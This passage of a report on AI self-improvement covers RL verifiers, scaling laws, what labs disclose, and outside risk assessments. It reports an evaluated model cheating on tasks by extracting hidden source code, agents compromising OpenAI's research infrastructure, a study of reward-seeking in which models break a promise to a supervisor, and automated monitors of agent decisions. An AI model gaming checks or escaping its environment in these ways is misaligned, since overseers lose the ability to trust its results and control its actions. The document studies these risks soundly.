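A lab also adds verifiers and practice environments. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A wider range of problems may help the model learn more general skills, but every new verifier may have its own weaknesses. The science questions, for example, are multiple choice, so the model can be rewarded for a lucky guess, as it could in STaR. Good verifiers also take a lot of work to build. DeepSeek collected more than 7,000 programming contest problems whose original tests weren't public, so it had an earlier model write programs that generate tests. It then kept only the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught wrong ones.

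Some subjects have no reliable verifier. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness was too hard to determine. When it used a model to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek limited such rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. A method that works well with an answer key may do much worse when a lab extends it to writing or advice. The US think tank IFP also questions whether gains on problems with checkable answers transfer to messier tasks.

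Some problems appear only in long training runs. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, roughly 175 times as many as the three-day university run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments at Meta. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were hitting the length limit. The university run would have ended long before that point, so a paper about it would not have reported the problem.

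Small numerical differences can change how well a method works at scale. One program generates answers and another trains the model on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling on its pass rate from 52% to 61%. A lab could therefore reject a good method because of a rounding error, or fix the error and get good results from a method that a university had abandoned.

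Combining methods also changes how much each one helps. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Most removals slowed learning but barely changed the performance ceiling. The arithmetic fix, which added nine points on its own, made little difference to the full recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again on a larger one. A university paper usually measures a method's benefit over a simple baseline, but a lab's pipeline may already provide most of that benefit.

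### Predicting a long run from a short one

If reinforcement learning followed predictable curves, outsiders could estimate what a method would do at a scale they can't afford. Khatri and colleagues tested this mainly on mathematics problems with the 8-billion-parameter model. They described the pass rate R after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

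Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is now the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For their longest run, they fitted the curve to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely, and the curve's estimated ceiling was 64.5%. Fitted to the same data, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100%.

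The fitted curves also show how a short test can favour the wrong option. With a batch size of 768 (the number of answers behind each update to the weights), the model's ceiling was 61.0% and its C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, the ceiling was 64.5% but C_mid was 10,909. On these curves, the smaller batch reaches about half of its total gain after 2,500 GPU-hours, while the larger one reaches only 8%. Someone who stopped there would choose the smaller batch, even though its ceiling is lower.

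This is good evidence that a lab can predict the second half of a long run from the first half, but much weaker evidence that a university can predict a lab's results, because most of these extrapolations only doubled the compute. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, since early training is often erratic. The 576-hour university run would fall entirely within the part they left out.

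In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated further, but they studied two video games instead of language models. They used small runs to predict good training settings for runs with ten times the compute. In one game, the predicted settings earned an average score of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings they found. They also predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute, but only when they measured it with Elo, a relative rating best known from chess. The average score was much harder to extrapolate. In the other game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and they doubt that every reinforcement learning problem has a scaling law.

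### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often express a method's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to get the same benefit without the method. If an old method needs 150 GPU-hours to match what a new one achieves in 100, the new method's gain is 1.5. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Davidson and others and extend it from a single number to a function of compute, f(C). Training with the old method on compute C matches training with the new one on C / f(C).

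Suppose a university measures a gain of 1.5 in a run of 100 GPU-hours, and a lab then uses the method for 100,000 GPU-hours. An outsider who assumes the gain stays the same will predict a result that would take the old method 150,000 GPU-hours. The table compares that prediction with three possible outcomes. The last column shows the gain the university would measure in a second test with ten times the original compute, if the gain changed at a steady rate.

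| Gain in the lab | Old-method compute needed to match it | Outsider's prediction | Gain in a test at 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110,000 GPU-hours | 36% too high | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 150,000 GPU-hours | Correct | 1.5 |
| 4 | 400,000 GPU-hours | 63% too low | 2.1 |

The outsider's first prediction is the same in all three cases because the original test can't distinguish them. The second test helps, since the outsider would predict 1.1 at the lab's scale after a result of 1.35, and 4 after a result of 2.1. But a 10% measurement error is enough to confuse 1.35 with 1.5, and the predictions also depend on the trend continuing over another hundredfold increase in compute.

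An outsider could underestimate a lab's progress by more than they could overestimate it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute budgets for notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, if the gain applied to all of a lab's training, an outsider who took a gain of 4 to be 1.5 would underestimate the lab's progress by about eight months. One who took a gain of 1.1 to be 1.5 would overestimate it by less than three months. Forecasters who combine compute and better methods into one figure, "effective compute", can make either mistake. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses this figure, acknowledges that it doesn't capture progress that differs by scale.

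Reinforcement learning creates a further problem for compute-equivalent gain. If a new method raises the performance ceiling, the old method may never match it, however much compute it gets. In Khatri and colleagues' fits, the smaller batch could never reach a pass rate of 63%, so the larger batch's compute-equivalent gain is infinite at that level, though it is below 1 early in training.

### Whether gains depend on scale

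Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Combining the innovations improved it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

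The gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, however, grew from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain. Together, this gain and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from new methods, and that an important method may look unimpressive in a small test.

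The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. Its experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning or scaffolds. The study is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but it gives little indication of which self-improvement methods would produce such gains.

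*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. Its extreme example sets capability equal to min(Q, T) × T, where Q is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising Q from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing until the developer gets more compute. A very good method could therefore be almost useless to a university but valuable to a lab with more compute.

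An optimizer's speedup can shrink or grow as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared several optimizers with AdamW, a standard choice. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon, which Moonshot adopted, shrank to about 1.1 times, and Muon no longer improved performance on other tasks. *Adaptive Memory Momentum via a Model-Based Framework for Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) found that its own optimizer's speedup grew from 1.11 times at 20 million parameters to 1.54 times at 1 billion.

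Even experiments that make the same comparison can get different results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Adam, a close relative of AdamW, over the simpler SGD stayed constant as compute grew. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports that AdamW's advantage over SGD increased in an experiment with small transformers. The two experiments used different settings, and Gundlach and colleagues found SGD very hard to tune, so tuning may explain part of the disagreement.

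Poor tuning may also explain why many methods seem to fade at larger scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained many small language models with different settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only four settings per model size, they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they could estimate one accurately.

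If a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with an old one on default settings, some of the measured gain comes from the tuning. That part will tend to disappear in larger models, which are less sensitive to their settings. When DeepSeek's researchers compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO once they had tuned it. Lourie and colleagues think well-tuned small experiments can be informative, though they studied only pretraining and tested models no larger than 268 million parameters.

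### What a published small-scale result predicts

There are good reasons to think most academic methods help less at scale. Small models are sensitive to tuning, gains overlap when a lab combines methods, and researchers have more reason to publish a large gain than a small one. DeepSeek also tried two popular research ideas, scoring each reasoning step and searching through a tree of partial answers. Neither was worth using in its large-scale training, although both can help a finished model choose among answers. An outsider should expect the method in a randomly chosen paper to produce a smaller gain in a lab than the published one.

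Some gains fade at scale, some stay the same, and a few grow. Reinforcement learning on checked answers helped DeepSeek's large models far more than most of its small ones. A small-scale result is better evidence that a method can work than of how much it would help a lab. The evidence is strongest when researchers test a method at several sizes, tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and train long enough to estimate where performance levels off. No study has followed a representative sample of self-improvement methods from university papers to frontier-scale training, so nobody knows what share of them fade.

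Even if most methods' gains shrink at scale, the average gain can hold up. Suppose ten methods each have a published gain of 1.5. At a lab's scale, seven fall to 1.1, two stay at 1.5 and one rises to 4. The average is 1.47, close to the published figure, though only two of the ten methods have a gain near it. If the lab drops the seven weaker methods because they aren't worth the added complexity, the remaining three average 2.3. An outsider who knows only that a paper exists should therefore expect its method's gain to shrink, but one who learns that a lab still uses the method after large-scale tests should expect a larger gain, possibly exceeding the published one.

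## What labs publish and what they withhold

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab still uses a method after large-scale tests unless the lab says so. Labs once disclosed such details in technical papers. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the amount of training text (about 300 billion tokens) and settings such as the learning rate. It also listed the five collections of text in the training mix and the share of each. A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60% and Wikipedia 3%. Because Wikipedia is small, training went through its text about 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of the crawl. OpenAI admitted that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

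With these figures, anyone can estimate how much computation the training took. A model needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10²³.

In the paper, OpenAI described two of the collections only as books from the internet. Authors who later sued the company alleged that the books came from pirate libraries.

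GPT-3 had no post-training. When OpenAI added it, the company also described how it was done. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. The company used roughly 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 to train a model that predicts which answers people prefer, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning against that model.

OpenAI stopped publishing this kind of detail with GPT-4 in March 2023. Citing competition and safety, the company gave "no further details" in the model's technical report about its size, hardware, training data or training method.

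### What system cards contain

A system card, which Google calls a model card, is a document that a lab releases with a new model, mainly to report safety tests. It usually has a short section on training. The table compares the GPT-3 paper with the 2025 cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| | GPT-3 paper | Claude Opus 4 card | GPT-5 card | Gemini 3 Pro card |
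|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Next-token prediction, with settings | Human feedback, Constitutional AI, character training | Reinforcement learning, type not given | Reinforcement learning, type not given |
| Data sources | Five collections, with sizes and shares | Broad categories, such as public web data and opted-in users' data | Broad categories | Broad categories |
| Reward | None used | Human preferences and written principles | A score for sycophancy; none given for reasoning | Not given |
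| Model-generated data | None reported | "Generated internally", with no further detail | Not stated | Listed as a source, with no amount or purpose |

The cards contain almost nothing to help an outsider look for a self-improvement method. Google's mention of synthetic data could refer to a STaR-style loop on mathematics problems, a model that paraphrases web pages, or something else. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 learned through reinforcement learning to refine its thinking and recognise its mistakes, which also describes most other reasoning models.

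The labs are more forthcoming about training for safety. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is a self-improvement method. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model judges which answers follow the principles better, and its judgements supply the reward. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that the company scored answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and used the score as a reward. The card does not describe the rewards for mathematics or code, though OpenAI could have done so just as briefly.

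OpenAI didn't publish a fuller account of GPT-5's training than the system card. Comparing a system card with a research paper is a little unfair, because a system card isn't meant to let anyone rebuild the model.

A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also shows a decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had changed some criteria since 2024, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The index also covers energy use and rules for users, among other things, so a lab could raise its score considerably without describing its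 training methods.

### Limits on publication

Labs also restrict research papers that aren't tied to a model release. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

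A six-month embargo only delays a paper, and not for much longer than a conference takes to review one. The approval process probably has a greater effect, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper. If Google DeepMind found that a university's self-improvement method worked well on its largest models, a paper saying so would be an obvious candidate for the "strategic" label. A paper about a method that failed would be easier to approve, though researchers have less reason to write one. The published record could therefore understate how useful university methods are to labs.

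Anthropic and OpenAI have also both sought control over what outside evaluators publish about them, according to a Reuters report relayed by Linford (2026) in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*. At around the same time, the two companies were telling British lawmakers that voluntary pledges were not enough.

### What labs report about automated research

In 2026, labs began voluntarily disclosing how much of their research is done by AI. As recently as March, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026), outsiders had "very limited visibility" into how much AI tools were speeding up development. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published several sets of measurements.

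Anthropic published its first major report in June. According to The Decoder, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering the production codebase, but the real productivity gain is unclear. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write a thousand lines where a good engineer would write fifty. Claude also reviews every proposed change to the codebase. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a retrospective test in which these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

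OpenAI followed on 6 September with *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading lab.

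The most concrete figures measure how much agents are used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents consumed more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Agents now put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June they put in less total effort than the human staff.

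These figures measure the effort that goes into the research. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps one answer, the agents' recorded effort quadruples, but the lab still gets only one fix. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its metrics might suggest. Help Net Security also reports that agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

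OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more in every phase over the year, though they rarely did high-level planning. One phase, building code and datasets, would include both writing a filter to select a model's own best answers for training and speeding up a slow data-loading program. A chart of activity by phase therefore can't distinguish building part of a self-improvement method from routine maintenance.

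On 17 September, Anthropic introduced an index of how far it has automated its research, which it plans to update regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A Chinese technology news article, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how it works:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
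2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

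The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of work in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead a quarter of them. Claude also did the rating, and human ratings of a random sample would help show whether it is too generous or too strict.

Anthropic's figures are more informative about supervision. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in every 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People read about 50 of the highest-priority ones. The company also published how it divided its computing power between safety research and other work during one week in July. It cautioned that the share doesn't measure the overall effort, because safety research usually needs less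 compute.

ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also encouraged its competitors to share similar metrics. It quotes Elon Musk, who said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving xAI's Grok models. His statement describes a trend but includes no figure that anyone could check.

Two labs with identical figures could be using AI in very different ways. Suppose AI leads 26% of the research at both, but agents at the first mostly repair data software and build dashboards, while agents at the second design the problems, verifiers and filters that determine what the next model learns. A flaw in the second lab's agents could pass into later models much more directly, but readers couldn't tell that from the 26% figure.

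When the work is public, outsiders can see which methods an agent changes. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released "autoresearch", which Transformer describes as a small training setup that runs on one GPU and lets an agent modify its own training code. Anyone can run it and read each change the agent makes.

Later disclosures also focused on speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met, roughly, when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on a METR assessment she did not work on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential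 RSI in 2027*, gives that assessment's central estimate as about a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

Figures on how much of a lab's research is automated reveal little that competitors can use. A competitor can't copy anything from the fact that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, but could copy the best verifier Claude built if Anthropic described it. Labs may therefore continue to publish more about how much they automate while saying no more about their methods.

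### What still gets out

The most detailed accounts of training come from developers that release their models' weights. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, another model picked the best, and Meta used the selected answers for further training. For mathematics, Meta also kept step-by-step solutions that reached the correct answer. The report is clear evidence that a frontier lab used the same basic loop as STaR in a released model, but not that Meta got the idea from STaR.

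Meta also reported that training its largest model on code the model had written did not help and could make it worse. Results improved when Meta ran the programs and used errors and test results to decide which to keep. These findings would have been useful to anyone who had read only about successful small-scale experiments.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 gives results for the half of SEAL that takes less compute, rewriting documents before training. Training ten times on the original texts gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while training once on ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Moonshot released K2 a month after the SEAL paper appeared, so it almost certainly didn't get the idea from SEAL. Moonshot also reported that, for tasks with no checkable answer, it had the model compare its own answers using written criteria and used those judgements as a reward.

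Reports like these are good evidence of what works in large models, but only indirect evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic does. They also depend on developers being willing to keep publishing. Companies that give away weights have a reason to publish, because they benefit when others understand and build on their models. That reason mostly disappears if they start to keep their best models closed.

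Labs with closed models still publish some research. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important computing routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This is much more useful than a general statement about automation because it specifies what the AI system changed and how much difference it made. In April 2026, Anthropic published details of a safety research experiment in which, according to The Next Web, nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings through a common forum. It seems easier for a lab to publish a method when the aim is safety, or when a competitor can't easily use the result.

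Staff statements are more frequent but much vaguer. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. That sense includes a model writing code for its successor, so his statement adds little to Anthropic's code figures. OpenAI likewise announced in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself.

Accounts of accidents can contain more detail. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which ran software in isolated environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. In August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions after tests suggested that its Astra model might have advanced hacking abilities. The following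 week, computing power for models of that class fell by about 59%, while computing power for other models rose by about 17%, making up most of the difference. OpenAI published these details to explain its safety measures, but they also showed outsiders how its training depends on containers and how quickly it can move computing power from one class of models to another.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

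The simplest reason to publish less is cost. If five researchers, each paid $1.9 million a year, spent three months on a paper, their time would cost the lab about $2.4 million, and they could have spent it improving the next model. But a lab could name the main methods in a system card in an afternoon. Refusing to publish also has drawbacks, because many researchers want public credit for their work. One former Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer.

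Misuse is a more serious concern. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. A self-improvement method can be dangerous because it works on many kinds of tasks. If a lab explains how to train a model on mathematics problems using a verifier, someone could replace the problems with computer systems to break into and reward the model for each successful attack. Publication could also help less careful developers catch up.

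This is a good argument against releasing code, training settings and dangerous practice environments. It is weaker against disclosing that a model trained on its own filtered answers, since the general idea has been public for years. Without that information, safety researchers don't know which weaknesses to look for. If they knew that a model had learned from a judge that was easy to fool, they could test whether it had learned to fool people too.

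Labs also want to prevent copying by distillation. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users in 2024 and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold*, reports that Anthropic has sealed Claude's reasoning for the same purpose. Distillation can be effective. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did far better after fine-tuning on R1's answers than after its own reinforcement learning. But distillation requires many of a model's outputs, and a sentence in a system card about how the lab trained the model would not supply them. The risk of distillation therefore justifies hiding a model's reasoning much more than hiding its training method.

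Competition may be the main reason labs withhold details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that competition mattered more than safety in the decision to withhold GPT-4's details, though he expected safety to become more important. A lab that spends heavily to learn which methods work at scale has little reason to let its rivals skip the same experiments.

Critics can reply that rivals will learn a secret method anyway by hiring people who know it. Suppose 30 people at a lab understand a method, and each has a 4% chance of moving to a rival in a given year. The chance that at least one moves that year is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71%. Secrecy would then mostly delay the lab's competitors, while the public, university researchers and outside assessors might never learn about the method.

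The argument is partly right, but it understates how well secrecy works. If only three people understand the method, the chance falls to about 12%, which may be why OpenAI kept Strawberry's workings secret even from most of its own staff. Someone who moves may know only one part of the method, and trade secret law limits what they can tell a new employer. Even if the method reaches a rival, a six-month delay can be very valuable when companies release new models several times a year. Secrecy also works against smaller developers and universities that can't afford to hire from frontier labs. The critics' argument is stronger for older methods. Once several labs know how a method works, secrecy no longer protects them from each other, and mostly keeps the method from people outside the industry.

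Field and colleagues heard similar arguments when they asked researchers whether labs would keep research-capable models internal. Competitive advantage came up as a reason to do so in 12 of the 25 interviews, limited compute in ten, and security in six. The compute argument is that chips serving customers are unavailable for research. Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency to reduce the risks.

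Participants also gave reasons why labs might release such models, most commonly financial pressure, which came up in ten interviews. One start-up founder argued that holding a model back is expensive because labs have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. This pressure applies much less to training methods, because a lab can sell access to a model without explaining how it trained it. Participants thought that leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting might reveal some capabilities, but people usually boast about what a model can do, and that doesn't require revealing how the lab achieved it.

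## What outside risk assessors can and cannot see

A lab mostly decides how much outside assessors learn beyond what it publishes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports and marks whether the developer took part. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights, so METR didn't need their permission. METR accepts no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

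### What an assessor receives

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is typical of partnerships between labs and outside assessors. METR (2026) could prompt the final model and a "railfree" version, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding scaffold and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR used software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded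 attempts that involved cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI R&D, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

METR's evaluations of Anthropic's models also depended on company information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on questionnaire answers, an interview with one staff member and the scores it received for 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had the same amount of time and used five tasks. It assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what its developers intend.

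None of these descriptions of access mentions training data, reward functions or earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model from during training). METR can still learn about training when a lab chooses to discuss it. For example, it knew that OpenAI refrained from training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, a practice that would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions. But an assessor with this level of access usually couldn't tell whether a lab had used a STaR-style filter, a judge that is easy to fool, or any other method from a university paper.

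Companies also have some control over what METR publishes. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 evaluations before METR signed off on them. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

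METR had much deeper access for its assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic, published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

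METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic credited AI with a considerable speedup, but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

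METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted parts of its assessment, and to say whether its findings depended on what was removed. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions. If some of it concerned a self-improvement method, METR may know about the method but be unable to discuss it.

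AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology. Labs give AISI early access voluntarily. In November 2024, for example, AISI and its US counterpart published results from tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release. They tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Such tests can help a government find out whether a model could assist an attacker, but they reveal little about how the lab gave the model that ability.

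### How one hidden method affects a forecast

Forecasters usually have less access than METR or AISI. Suppose frontier models gain one point a month on a capabilities index, and the leading lab's best model is at 100. A forecaster who reads every public paper finds nothing that would change the trend, and predicts a score of 112 in a year. Three months later, the lab scales up a university's self-improvement method without telling anyone. The method might add 3 points once, or it might make all later progress 50% faster.

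| Time from the forecast | Forecast | Actual score with a single gain | Actual score with faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 106 | 109 | 107.5 |
| 12 months | 112 | 115 | 116.5 |
| 24 months | 124 | 127 | 134.5 |

If the method gives a single gain, the forecast stays 3 points too low, equivalent to three months of progress at the old rate. If it speeds up progress, the error keeps growing:

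error = (k − 1) × r × t

Here r is the old rate, k is the factor by which the method speeds it up, and t is the time since the lab adopted it. After a year the error is 0.5 × 1 × 9 = 4.5 points, and after two years it is 10.5.

When the lab releases a model, the forecaster can correct only part of the error. If public models are six weeks behind internal ones, the best public model after a year of faster progress scores 114.25, which shows only half of the 4.5-point error. After a single gain instead of faster progress, it would score 113.5. The two scores differ by less than a point, so the forecaster can't easily tell whether to expect the old rate or a faster one in the second year.

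The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic was larger than in this example. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who extrapolated the old rate for a year would have been about 11 months behind, or 6 to 22 months across that interval. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

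Hidden training methods may explain only a small part of this acceleration. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Even a full list of the lab's methods wouldn't have produced an accurate forecast, because a method's compute-equivalent gain can change so much with scale. Tracking the scores of released models works better for forecasting than counting papers, but there are no scores until there is a model to test. Toner and colleagues describe a possible "strategic surprise" in which AI research accelerates enormously inside companies but has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside them.

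### How rewards shape behaviour

A hidden training method can also affect what a model tries to do. A model trained with a verifier may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the verifier will accept. The two outcomes look the same as long as the verifier accepts only good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define "reward-seeking" as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt might have alerted the model to the test, so they changed its beliefs through fine-tuning:

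1. They produced two sets of synthetic documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each set.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish the work.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

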